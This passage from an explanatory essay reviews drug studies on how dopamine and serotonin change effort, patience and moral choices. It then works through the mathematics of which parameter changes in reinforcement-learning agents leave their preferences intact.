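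People with a high capacity were more willing to do hard work. Methylphenidate and sulpiride both increased willingness, but mainly in people with a low capacity. Sulpiride blocks D2 receptors, so it might be expected to reduce willingness instead. The usual explanation is that moderate doses mostly block the dopamine cells' own D2 receptors, so the cells release more dopamine. This is an assumption, and predictions based on it sometimes fail. In *A low dosage of the dopamine D2-receptor antagonist sulpiride affects effort allocation*, a preregistered trial with 203 participants, Ohmann, Kuper and Wacker (2020) expected men given 200 mg to work harder for rewards, but the results went against the prediction.

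In the same Dutch project, Hofmans, Papadopetraki and colleagues (2020), in *Methylphenidate boosts choices of mental labor over leisure*, offered another 50 people 2 euros to repeat a tedious colour-memory task, or between 0.10 and 2.20 euros to spend the same time as they liked. On placebo, the 46 people in the analysis chose the task 38% of the time. On 20 mg of methylphenidate they chose it more often ($p = 0.007$, partial eta squared 0.15).

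This experiment tested two competing theories. If background dopamine signals the opportunity cost of time, a drug that raises it should make an hour of tedious work seem a worse use of time, and people should choose to rest. If dopamine instead gives more weight to benefits than to costs, as in OpAL, they should choose to work. The result favours OpAL, at least for mental work. The opportunity-cost theory better explains how fast people respond. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes an experiment by Beierholm and colleagues in which people responded faster when their recent rewards had been higher, and levodopa strengthened that link.

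Methylphenidate made people more willing to work regardless of how many colours they had to remember, and this effect did not reliably depend on the money offered either ($p = 0.062$). It resembles the constant push towards gambling that Timmer and colleagues found in medicated Parkinson's patients. But participants knew that both the payment and the repeat of the task were hypothetical, so they could agree to the work without expecting to do it.

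Anything people learn about effort while on methylphenidate could outlast the dose. In *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025), 100 people learned by trial and error which of three buttons went with each picture, in sets of two to five pictures. They then took a surprise test in which they chose which of two pictures had earned more. People implicitly learn to associate a penalty with the more demanding sets, and methylphenidate weakened that learning. The drug also raised accuracy, but the evidence that it did so by raising the learning rate did not survive correction for multiple comparisons.

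A student who revised on methylphenidate might therefore learn to think of the subject as slightly less of a chore. The experiment can't show this, because people learned and took the test in the same session, while the drug was still active. In *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning*, Jarvis, Obawede and colleagues (2026) instead used a dose of sulpiride high enough to block dopamine receptors on the receiving cells. Among 42 people, effort changed the learning rate of those on placebo but not of those on sulpiride. Dopamine does seem to influence how effort affects learning, but nobody has yet tested people after the drug has cleared.

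### More effort, worse effort

People who take stimulants to study or work usually want better results, which more effort doesn't guarantee. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy adults 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil (a drug for narcolepsy that also raises dopamine) and a placebo, one in each of four sessions at least a week apart. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which capsule was which.

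The participants then solved knapsack problems. Each problem had 10 or 12 items with different weights and values, and the aim was to pack the most valuable set without exceeding a weight limit. An obvious method is to add items in order of value per unit of weight, starting with the highest. This solves the easy problems, but in the hard ones it works only after the right one to four items have been packed. Trying items at random achieves little, because there are too many possible combinations.

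| | Dextroamphetamine | Methylphenidate | Modafinil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra time per problem (seconds) | 18.8 | 29.1 | 9.1 (not significant) |
| Extra moves of items in or out | 7.2 | 6.1 | 1.9 (not significant) |

When people took methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones on placebo. They found the best answer about half the time, no more often than on placebo. On all three drugs, the average value they gained per move fell by as much as if the problems had become one and a half steps harder on a scale from zero to four. Their first full knapsack also had fewer items in common with the best one. Bowman and colleagues conclude that people searched less systematically on the drugs.

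The total value of the knapsacks fell too ($p = 0.02$), but only by about 0.003 on a scale where 1 is the best possible knapsack. People on the drugs worked considerably longer for nearly the same result. For someone with an exam the next morning, the extra time could matter more than the lost value.

These results don't suggest that the participants wanted something different. They had the same aim on every visit, but on the drug they worked harder at it and used a worse method. The experimenters never told them whether an answer was right, so they had to decide when to stop, and a drug that makes continuing more attractive would delay that decision.

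### Attention, or wakefulness and reward?

Doctors prescribe stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and the common explanation is that the drugs strengthen the brain's attention systems. Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, looked for this effect in scans of 5,795 American children aged 8 to 11, of whom 337 had taken a stimulant that morning. The scans measured connectivity, which is how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together, while the children rested.

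The largest differences were in regions for movement and sensation, whose connectivity varies with how awake a person is. The pattern resembled that of children who slept longer (correlation 0.58). Smaller differences appeared in the salience network, which helps people decide whether to persist with something or switch to something more rewarding. The attention networks did not differ significantly, though the sample gave a 95% chance of detecting a difference. The same main changes appeared in five healthy adults who took 40 mg of methylphenidate.

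Seventy-six of the children had a stimulant prescription but had not taken the drug that day. Their connectivity did not differ significantly from that of children without a prescription, as we should expect if the drug's effect is temporary. But a small lasting difference could go undetected in a group of 76, since even the drug's largest effects were modest (about 0.17 of a standard deviation).

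Stimulants' link with reward is less certain than their link with wakefulness. Kay and colleagues suggest that stimulants make dull tasks such as maths homework seem more worth doing, so a child stops looking for something better. But a resting scan doesn't measure how worthwhile a task seems, and the connections of the nucleus accumbens, which is central to reward, did not differ in the children on stimulants. The evidence on attention is also mixed. *Methamphetamine modulates functional connectivity signatures of sustained attention and arousal* reports changes in the connectivity patterns for both attention and arousal. These patterns overlap, so part of the disagreement may be over which connections count as attention connections.

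Stimulants improved the school grades of the children who had ADHD or slept too little, but not those of well-rested children without ADHD. Trials in adults also find little benefit. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies of people who were not short of sleep. It found overall effects of 0.21 standard deviations for methylphenidate, 0.12 for modafinil and none for dextroamphetamine. At 0.21, the typical person on the drug scores better than about 58% of people on placebo. Methylphenidate had larger effects on recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). An earlier meta-analysis, *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015), pooled methylphenidate and amphetamine across 48 studies with 1,409 participants and also found small gains.

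Many users are convinced the drugs help them more than this. In one experiment, *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, the drug improved participants' sense of wellbeing but none of the abilities tested. People who feel good and have worked longer can easily conclude that their work was better.

### Why the same dose moves people in opposite directions

A drug can have a small average effect because large effects in different people cancel out. The standard explanation is baseline dependence, in which a drug's effect varies with the level a person starts from. Performance rises with dopamine up to some best level and then falls, forming an upside-down U.

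The simplest such curve scores a person at level $x$ as $-(x - x^*)^2$, where $x^*$ is the best level. If a dose raises the level by $s$, the score changes by

$$s\,[\,2(x^* - x) - s\,]$$

The dose helps only people who start more than $s/2$ below the best level. Take an invented scale with the best level at 10:

| Starting level | Change from a dose of 4 | Change from a dose of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
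| 2 | +48 | +64 |
| 5 | +24 | +16 |
| 8 | 0 | −32 |
| 10 | −16 | −64 |

The larger dose lowers the average score of these four people by 4 points, but it raises one person's score by 64 and lowers another's by 64. If a trial reported only the average, the drug would appear to do almost nothing. Someone who starts at 5 gains less from the larger dose than from the smaller one.

The curve fits some of the evidence well. In *Ventral striatum supports Methylphenidate therapeutic effects on impulsive choices*, Martinez, Pasquereau and colleagues (2020) found that a low dose of methylphenidate made monkeys more willing to wait for a larger reward, while a higher dose had effects like those of a sedative. In Bowman's experiment, people whose moves were better than average on placebo tended to be worse than average on each drug, and vice versa (correlation −0.43 for methylphenidate). Chance alone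 is unlikely to produce this pattern, because a lucky score on one visit is usually followed by an ordinary score, not a poor one. But people who did better than average on methylphenidate also tended to do worse than average on dextroamphetamine, which works in a similar way. That is hard to explain with any curve, and suggests that 40 people were too few to estimate individual effects well.

The two experiments on mental effort are a harder test because they used a brain scan to measure baseline dopamine synthesis capacity separately from the choices. Methylphenidate increased willingness to work most in people with low capacity when the choice was between hard and easy work, but most in people with high capacity when the choice was between work and rest. Hofmans and colleagues suggest that the results differ because high-capacity people already preferred the hard, well-paid task, which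 left the drug little room to increase that preference, but tended to avoid work most when they could rest instead. Alternatively, the drug may have pushed those people past the best level for enjoying leisure, making rest less appealing.

Either explanation could be right, but the team proposed both after seeing the results. If every kind of choice can have its own best level, the curve can fit almost any pattern. Researchers can test it by naming the level and the direction beforehand, or by giving each person several doses and checking whether the effect reverses.

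Another mechanism doesn't assume a best dopamine level. *Effects of methylphenidate on reinforcement learning depend on working memory capacity* suggests that people with a large working memory (the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds) release more dopamine. Blocking the transporters that clear dopamine would raise their background level so much that brief bursts no longer stood out, and they would learn more slowly. In people who release less, the drug would mainly make each burst last longer, and they would learn faster. Working memory capacity should therefore predict whether the drug speeds up or slows down a person's learning.

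### Patience

A person's willingness to wait is closer to a value than their willingness to concentrate is. In the discounting formula $r/(1 + kd)$, a higher $k$ makes a person less patient. If someone can have 20 euros today or 30 euros in 40 days, a $k$ of 0.010 per day makes the later sum worth 21.43 euros to them, so they wait. A $k$ of 0.015 makes it worth 18.75 euros, so they take the 20. A drug that raised $k$ by half would therefore change their decision without changing what they know about the offer.

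In a 2010 study, Alex Pine and colleagues gave about a dozen healthy volunteers 150 mg of levodopa, the dopamine blocker haloperidol or a placebo on different days. On levodopa, people more often chose a smaller, sooner sum over a larger, later one. In the study's model, this came from steeper discounting of delayed money, not from a change in how much people valued larger sums. The finding attracted attention because it seemed to explain why patients on dopamine drugs act impulsively.

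It has not held up as a general effect. In the larger trial behind *Baseline impulsivity may moderate L-DOPA effects on value-based decision-making*, the same dose affected discounting only in the lighter half of participants, and there the effect depended on how impulsive they already were. Some other ways of raising dopamine seem to make people more patient. Harriet de Wit's team found this with amphetamine in 2002. *The catecholamine precursor Tyrosine reduces autonomic arousal and decreases decision thresholds* reports mixed evidence for the same effect with tyrosine, the amino acid from which the body makes dopamine and noradrenaline. In one analysis, tyrosine made choices less sensitive to delay, but the fall in the estimated discount rate, $k$, was not reliable.

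If dopamine set patience directly, people with different dopamine systems should also differ in patience. *Individual Differences in Dopamine Are Associated with Reward Discounting in Clinical Groups* used PET scans of 144 healthy adults and found no link between D2-like receptors and discounting of money over time. A meta-analysis of 307 people in 12 samples also found no link in healthy people. In addiction, lower dopamine measures went with steeper discounting, while in Parkinson's disease, obesity and ADHD, higher measures did. Pine's result may be true of some people at some doses, but a study of a dozen volunteers is too small to show which. *Pharmacological Modulation of Temporal Discounting*, a systematic review, found only 19 suitable drug studies in healthy people, which used several different tasks.

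### Harm and fairness

In 2015, Molly Crockett and colleagues published a study of moral choice in which 175 healthy people decided how many mildly painful electric shocks to trade for money. The shocks went to either the participant or an anonymous stranger, but the participant always kept the money. Some participants took 150 mg of levodopa, others took 30 mg of citalopram (an antidepressant that raises serotonin), and each drug had its own placebo group. From the choices, the researchers estimated how much money each person would forgo to prevent one shock.

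| | To spare themselves | To spare a stranger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Placebo | about 35p | about 44p |
| Citalopram | about 60p | about 73p |
| Levodopa | about 35p | about 35p |

Suppose people are offered money to give a stranger ten more shocks. At 50p per shock, or 5 pounds in total, a typical person on placebo accepts and a typical person on citalopram refuses. At 40p per shock, a typical person on placebo refuses and a typical person on levodopa accepts. These are value shifts under the definition used throughout, since people on the drug and on placebo get the same offers and information.

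On placebo, the price people put on a stranger's pain was about a quarter higher than the price they put on their own. Citalopram raised both prices by about two thirds and left the ratio between them almost unchanged (1.22 against 1.26). It seems to have made people give more weight to harm in general, or perhaps expect the shocks to hurt more, without making them more altruistic. Levodopa removed the extra weight on the stranger's pain and did not change the price people put on their own, so its effect was more specifically moral. This effect was smaller, about 9p a shock, and it comes from one comparison between separate groups of people.

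In the same year, Ignacio Sáez and colleagues gave 35 volunteers 200 mg of tolcapone or a placebo and had them divide money between themselves and a stranger. Tolcapone blocks an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. This enzyme matters most in the prefrontal cortex, where few transporters clear dopamine away. People shared more equally on tolcapone, and the team used a model to attribute this to a stronger dislike of unequal splits.

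Such models show how a small change in a parameter could produce a large one in behaviour. In a common version, someone who has $x$ when the other person has $y$ values the split at

$$U = x - \beta\,(x - y)$$

where $\beta$ measures the dislike of being ahead. Handing over one euro costs 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so it raises $U$ whenever $\beta$ is above one half. A person with $\beta$ at 0.45 keeps everything. If a drug raises it to 0.55, the same person gives until the two are equal. Real people don't flip so cleanly, and the effect in Sáez's volunteers was modest.

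Levodopa and tolcapone both increase dopamine signalling, but levodopa reduced people's concern for a stranger and tolcapone increased it. Perhaps the brain region where dopamine rises matters more than its overall level, or decisions about harm and money are separate enough that the results don't conflict. One of the effects may also not be real, and other laboratories would need to repeat both experiments with larger samples to find out.

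### Weeks and months of treatment

Millions of people take serotonin drugs every day for years, so lasting effects matter more than those of one dose. The best-known evidence comes from people with depression. In 2009 Tony Tang and colleagues reported a trial that randomly assigned 240 patients to the antidepressant paroxetine, a placebo or cognitive therapy. Patients on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood), and 3.5 times as much in extraversion, as placebo patients whose depression had improved by the same amount.

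The ratios look very large partly because the placebo patients' personality scores barely changed. But the comparison does rule out the simplest objection, that people describe themselves as more outgoing and less anxious whenever their depression lifts. Among patients who got better on paroxetine, those whose neuroticism fell further were less likely to relapse, which suggests that the questionnaire measured a real change. The patients changed in how they tended to feel and how easily they mixed with people. Tang's team did not measure what the patients thought was worth pursuing.

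Studies of healthy people on these drugs are much smaller. In the 1990s, Brian Knutson's team gave about 50 volunteers paroxetine or a placebo for four weeks. Those on paroxetine were less hostile and cooperated more with a partner. In 2023, Christelle Langley and colleagues gave 66 volunteers escitalopram, a close relative of citalopram, or a placebo for at least three weeks. Those on escitalopram responded less strongly to reward and punishment when learning which option was better. In the team's model, learned values had less influence on choice, much as with a lower inverse temperature. The drug weakened the pull of everything rather than making people want something new, which may be related to the emotional flatness that many patients on these drugs complain of.

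Long-term stimulant users differ on whether the drug makes them someone else. Ilina Singh interviewed 151 British and American children, many of whom took stimulants for ADHD. Most of those on medication did not feel that it turned them into robots or took away their real selves, and they tended to say that it helped them stop and think before doing things they would regret. Meika Loe and Leigh Cuttino interviewed college students in the United States, who were more divided. Some felt less sociable and less themselves on the drug, took it for exams, and stopped when they wanted their usual personality back.

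Methylphenidate made it easier for many of the children to do what they endorsed, whereas the agonist made this harder for the man who fought with himself outside the massage parlour. The students describe a change of style that they can choose to accept for a few hours. But people who dislike a drug tend to stop taking it, so interviews with current users will miss some of them. Parents also decide whether many of the children take the drug, and the children may have learned to repeat the reasons they were given.

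### Effort, style or goals

It is hard to tell whether a single dose of methylphenidate changes a person's goals. Hofmans's volunteers chose work over rest more often on the drug when given the same offers. This could reflect a change in what they value, but methylphenidate also reduces fatigue. If the work would feel easier on the drug, then the drug made the option more pleasant without changing the volunteers' values, much as levodopa lets a stiff patient go out. Asking people on the drug to make binding choices about work they will do next week, after the drug has cleared, would distinguish between these explanations.

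Levodopa doesn't affect the pain a stranger feels, so if participants accept less money to inflict that pain, the drug must have changed how they weigh it or how vividly they imagine it. Of all the effects in healthy people, this is the closest to a change of goals, but it rests on a single experiment. It is also a change in how much weight the stranger's pain gets, since the volunteers still turned down money to spare the stranger, and 35p a shock is well within the normal variation between people who have taken no drug.

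Nobody has reported asking volunteers whether they stand by the lower price once the levodopa has worn off, which would be the most informative question. Volunteers who stood by it would have to say that the extra 9p had been a mistake all along. If the lower price embarrassed them, they would be judging the drugged choice as a lapse, as patients often judge their gambling.

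## Which parameter changes leave an agent's preferences unchanged

Levodopa seemed to reduce how much money volunteers would give up to spare a stranger pain, but we don't know which step of their decision it altered. A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards which actions to take, is easier to study because its designer can change one quantity and calculate the effect. Some changes provably never alter what the agent should prefer, while the effect of others depends on the choices it faces.

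### Doya's proposal

In 2002 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya matched four neuromodulators to four quantities in such an agent. He restates the scheme in *Meta-Learning*, a course chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST).

| Neuromodulator | Quantity | What a higher value does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dopamine | Prediction error, $\delta$ | Raises learned values |
| Serotonin | Discount factor, $\gamma$ | Gives later rewards more weight |
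| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, $\beta$ | Makes the agent pick its favourite option more consistently |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, $\alpha$ | Makes each experience change learned values more |

If the scheme were exactly right, a drug that acted only on serotonin would change a person's patience and nothing else. In *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024) built a learning program on part of the scheme, but they warn that the scheme may be too simple. Some of the four pairings have held up much better than others since 2002.

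The dopamine pairing has lasted best. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call it one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience, though a controversial one. The signal may also cover more than reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats learning which neutral cue followed another, with no reward involved. Dopamine release tracked errors in those predictions too. A drug that distorts the signal might therefore change what an animal expects to happen as well as what it values.

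Dopamine neurons seem to have different discount factors, whereas Doya's scheme gives the agent only one. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) trained eight mice to associate four smells with water after different delays, from 0.6 to 9.4 seconds. Some neurons responded strongly only to the smell with the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined slowly as the delay grew. Across 50 neurons, the discount factor averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Water ten seconds away has 0.3% of the weight of water now at a discount factor of 0.56, and 7% at 0.77, one standard deviation higher.

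Masset and colleagues also recorded neurons while mice travelled along a virtual corridor towards a reward. The average discount factor in this task was 0.42, and neurons with a high discount factor in one task tended to have a high one in the other (correlation 0.45 across 43 neurons). This suggests that the discount factor is a property of the cell rather than the task. But the neurons' discount factors did not match the animals' patience, measured by how they licked while waiting for the water.

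The discount factor also varies between regions. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in rats reflect rewards over the longest time horizon in the ventral striatum and the shortest in the dorsolateral striatum. This finding complicates the simple idea that overdosing the ventral striatum with dopamine makes patients short-sighted.

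The evidence that serotonin makes animals and people more willing to wait for rewards is respectable but not consistent. Serotonin neurons in rats fire more while the animals wait for a reward, and mice wait longer when researchers activate those neurons with light. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) combined 107 drug studies in healthy volunteers. Raising serotonin reduced the discounting of rewards by 0.35 standard deviations, though the confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.67. Raising dopamine reduced it by only 0.08. In *Effects of dopamine and serotonin on persistence for delayed rewards in humans* (Lempert, Zaneski and colleagues, 2026), 42 young adults waited longer for uncertain rewards on escitalopram, but the difference appeared only after the team adjusted for anxiety and the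 order of the sessions.

In *Methylphenidate, but not citalopram, decreases impulsive choice in rats*, however, the serotonin drug citalopram did not reduce impulsive choice. *Causal links between serotonin dynamics and cued fear learning* notes that other researchers think serotonin signals uncertainty, tracks reward or opposes dopamine. Lee and colleagues left serotonin out of their program because the evidence did not point to any one role.

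Noradrenaline seems to affect how random choices are, but studies disagree about the direction. Volunteers who took propranolol, which blocks some noradrenaline receptors, chose more randomly in *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff* and less randomly in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*. Atomoxetine, which raises noradrenaline, made choices less random in *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. An upside-down U relationship between noradrenaline and randomness could explain all three results, but it could also fit almost any other set of results. Doya based his pairing on short bursts of noradrenaline, which go with focused behaviour. A high background level goes with distraction, so Lee and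 colleagues made their program choose more randomly as its noradrenaline signal rose.

Recent work gives some support to the link between acetylcholine and the learning rate. *Accumbal acetylcholine signals associative salience during learning* reports that acetylcholine in the nucleus accumbens dips when an animal meets a cue, and that the dip grows as the cue becomes more informative. The dip persists when the cue's value falls, so it seems to reflect how much attention the cue deserves. But more acetylcholine does not always mean faster learning. In *Acetylcholine modulates prefrontal outcome coding during threat learning under uncertainty*, mice chose between a path where they got an unpleasant puff of air 75% of the time and one where they got it 25% of the time. Normal mice came to prefer the safer path. When researchers boosted acetylcholine signals at every puff, mice did not develop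 this preference, although they learned normally about threats that were certain.

So we can't assume that a given drug changes a given parameter, but we can still calculate what happens when a parameter changes, whatever causes the change.

### Reward gain

Suppose something multiplies every reward an agent receives by the same positive number $c$. An agent judges a course of action by the sum of its discounted rewards, and every such sum grows by the same factor:

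$$\sum_t \gamma^t (c\,r_t) = c \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

The best policy (the best rule for choosing an action in each situation) therefore stays the best, whether $c$ is 0.01 or 1,000.

Designers also add rewards to guide an agent while it learns, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. A designer can attach any number $\Phi$, called a potential, to each state the agent can be in. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra

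$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If a robot has a discount factor of 0.9, and the kitchen has a potential of 10 and the hall has 0, then moving from the hall to the kitchen adds 9 to the robot's reward, and moving back subtracts 10. The subtraction comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9, and the round trip adds nothing. On longer routes, the potential gained on each step cancels on the next, so only the potential of the starting state is left, provided the potential is zero wherever the task ends. All routes from the same start therefore change in value by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

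Ng and colleagues also proved that any other addition can change the best policy in some environment. If the robot earned 9 for entering the kitchen but lost nothing for leaving, it would do best to walk in and out forever. Similarly, an agent that earned reward for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in circles. In a known environment, more changes leave the best policy the same, such as making a bad option slightly less bad. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of these changes for each task.

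Even adding a constant to every reward can change an agent's preferences. Without discounting, an agent prefers a one-step task with a reward of 5 to a three-step task with a reward of 4 at the end. Adding 1 to the reward on every step makes the totals 6 and 7, which reverses the preference. An earlier calculation showed that a drug that adds the same amount to every prediction error leaves the differences between simple options unchanged. But if the brain computes an error on every play, a gambler who plays several hundred spins in an evening receives the bonus several hundred times.

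Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose learned values start from the potentials. Starting values don't affect what the agent eventually learns if it keeps trying every option. For a patient who has stopped a drug, an inflated value is in effect an unusual starting value, which more experience would correct. A value that is too low is harder to correct because the agent avoids the option.

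These guarantees disappear when the gain applies only to some rewards. Imagine a person choosing between two jobs:

| | Money | Company | Total | Total if money counts 1.6 times as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job A | 6 | 2 | 8 | 11.6 |
| Job B | 4 | 5 | 9 | 11.4 |

The two jobs tie when money counts 1.5 times as much as before. Multiplying the weights on both money and company by 1.5, or by 50, would leave job B ahead. Dopamine drugs probably act selectively, like the change to money alone, since they can make gains count for more without doing the same for losses.

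### Discount factor

A reward of size $R$ that arrives after $n$ steps is worth $\gamma^n R$ now. It ties with an immediate reward of 1 when

$$\gamma = R^{-1/n}$$

Below that value of $\gamma$, the agent takes the immediate reward.

| Later reward | Delay in steps | The agent takes 1 now if $\gamma$ is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.933 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.9891 |

Many programs use a discount factor of 0.99. Lowering it to 0.989 reverses the choice in the last row, while the choice in the top row would stay the same even at 0.9. An engineer who tested only the top row would conclude that the agent's preferences were robust. The range of discount factors that leaves all the agent's preferences unchanged depends on the closest choice it will face, and nobody knows which choice that is for an agent in an open-ended world.

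Lowering the discount factor affects choices about distant rewards much more. At 0.99, a reward ten steps away must be 1.11 times as large as an immediate one for the agent to prefer it, and at 0.98 it must be 1.22 times as large. For a reward 100 steps away, the required ratio rises from 2.7 to 7.5. The agent's preference reverses whenever the actual ratio falls between the old and new required ratios.

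Setting $\gamma$ very close to 1 would avoid most of these reversals, but it makes learning harder because, as OIST explains, predictions have to cover a longer future. An agent that earns 1 on every step learns values near $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. The prediction error is then mostly the difference between two large estimates, and the reward is a small part of it. Doya's rule of thumb for a goal $n$ steps away is $\gamma = 1 - 1/n$, which gives 0.9 for ten steps. At that value, the agent in the middle row of the table already takes the reward of 1.

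How quickly a change in $\gamma$ affects behavior depends on the agent. A planner that works out the consequences of each action applies the new discount factor at once and can return to the old one just as fast. An agent that only looks up learned values behaves as before at first, because it learned those values under the old discount factor. Its behavior changes as it relearns them, and if $\gamma$ returns to its old value, it has to relearn them again.

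An agent with many discount factors, like Masset's mice, has a third option. It can keep a learned value for each discount factor and change how much weight each value gets, which would take effect immediately without altering the values themselves. Masset and colleagues consider it an open question how the brain might adjust these weights and whether serotonin plays a part.

Such an agent can also change its preferences when no parameter changes. Suppose it gives equal weight to discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9. Offered a reward of 10 now or 16 two steps later, it values the later reward at 6.8 and takes the 10. If both rewards are five steps further off, it values them at 2.95 and 3.83 and prefers the 16. This can't happen with a single discount factor, because an equal delay multiplies both values by the same number. People reverse their preferences in the same way, like the smoker who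 meant to refuse a cigarette but then accepted it. This agent's ranking of rewards therefore depends on how far away they are, even without a drug.

### Inverse temperature

When an agent uses the softmax rule to choose between two options, it picks the worse one with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta g}}$$

where $g$ is the gap between their learned values. The better option remains the more likely choice at any positive $\beta$, so the agent's ranking never changes. How often it acts against that ranking can change a lot. With a gap of 5, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of the worse option from 0.7% to 7.6%.

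If the worse option is a slightly poorer meal, this hardly matters. If it is something the agent can't undo, the chance of choosing it even once matters most. Over 100 independent decisions, that chance rises from 49% to more than 99.9% when $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0.5. The effect also grows with the number of options. With one good option and 100 others that are each 5 worse, the agent picks the good one 60% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 11% at $\beta = 0.5$.

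A lower $\beta$ counts as a value shift under the definition used so far, but it would be strange to say that the agent had come to want the bad option. An observer could distinguish a fall in $\beta$ from a change in one learned value by looking at many choices. A fall in $\beta$ moves all of them towards chance, whereas a change in one learned value moves only the choices that involve it.

Removing all randomness isn't safe either. Zhang, Herman and Chao (2026), in *Neural noise enables accurate internal simulation of rare events*, trained a simulated brain network on sequences in which some events were rare, then froze what it had learned and let it generate sequences by itself. Without noise, one copy of the network cycled through a group of common events and never reached the rare ones, although its connections had recorded them, while another copy produced the rare events too often.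 Moderate noise brought both close to the true frequencies, and too much noise made them inaccurate again. The result concerns predictions rather than preferences, but an agent that plans by imagining what might happen would misjudge how likely a rare disaster is if its noise were set wrongly, even if its memory were accurate.

The softmax rule uses only the product of the inverse temperature $\beta$ and the learned values, so halving every reward eventually has the same effect on choice as halving $\beta$. A uniform change in reward gain therefore changes how closely the agent follows the best policy, even though it doesn't change which policy is best.

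### Learning rate

An agent with a learning rate of $\alpha$ in effect averages its last $1/\alpha$ or so experiences. Changing $\alpha$ equally for good and bad surprises mostly alters how fast the agent learns, while an unequal change alters what it learns, as with the roulette player.

Even an equal change has a side effect, because a fast learner's values swing more. If the rewards from an option have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, its learned value keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of

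$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}}$$

An agent can choose between a sure payment of 4 and a gamble that pays 10 or nothing with equal odds. The gamble is better because it pays 5 on average. An agent that keeps playing it will value it below 4 about a fifth of the time at a learning rate of 0.1, and 40% of the time at 0.5. An agent that always takes the option it values most would stop playing the first time this happened, and without further results it would never correct its estimate. Faster learning can therefore make an agent avoid risk permanently, unless it sometimes tries the option it thinks is worse.

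Drug studies don't suggest that neuromodulators change learning from reward and punishment equally. In the analysis by Mkrtchian and colleagues, raising dopamine improved learning from reward, or sensitivity to it, by 0.26 standard deviations, with no reliable effect on punishment. Raising serotonin improved learning from punishment, or sensitivity to it, by 0.32 standard deviations, with no reliable effect on reward. The dopamine result depends on the team's assumption that low doses of some drugs have the opposite effect to high doses. Few of the studies estimated learning rates separately, and those that did so for dopamine showed no clear pattern.

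### Where the guarantees weaken

The proofs concern the best policy for an agent that can keep a correct value for every situation. Larger agents can't do that, so they use function approximation, estimating values with a neural network whose connections serve many situations at once. Such a network may never reach the best policy, and multiplying its rewards changes how it trains. Engineers also often clip rewards, for example to a range from −1 to 1, to keep training stable. Suppose one action earns 0.8 once and another earns 0.3 twice, so the first is better. If all the rewards are multiplied by 3, the first action's 2.4 is clipped to 1 while the second earns 0.9 twice, which makes the second action better. Dopamine neurons have limits too, since one that has stopped firing can't signal an even greater disappointment.

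Shared connections also make changes hard to undo. *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks* (Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network overwrites what it knew before when it learns something new. If a network keeps learning while one of its parameters has an unusual setting, returning the parameter to its original value won't restore the overwritten connections.

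Continued learning weakens the guarantees even for an agent that stores each value separately. Suppose a man has learned that an evening of cards is worth 5 to him. He then takes a drug that doubles every reward, and while on it he discovers slot machines, which would be worth 4 without the drug. He learns a value of 8 for them and prefers them to cards, so he never finds out that cards would now be worth 10. The drug doubles all rewards equally, but he learned the value of cards before he took it. When the drug stops, he still ranks slot machines first until he has spent enough evenings at them to bring their learned value down.

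Lee and colleagues point out that when an agent's policy changes, so do the situations and rewards it encounters. An agent with a lower inverse temperature might choose a worse option 76 times in 1,000 decisions instead of seven. If repetition makes that option more rewarding, as it does with playing an instrument or taking an addictive drug, the gap in reward between the options may have closed by the time the inverse temperature returns to normal.

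The parameters also interact, so lowering the discount factor can make an agent's choices more random even when $\beta$ and its ranking of the options stay the same. Suppose an agent must commit to one of two steady incomes, 1.05 per step or 1 per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, their values differ by 5, and an agent with $\beta = 1$ picks the worse one 0.7% of the time. At 0.9, their values differ by only 0.5, and the same agent picks the worse one 38% of the time.

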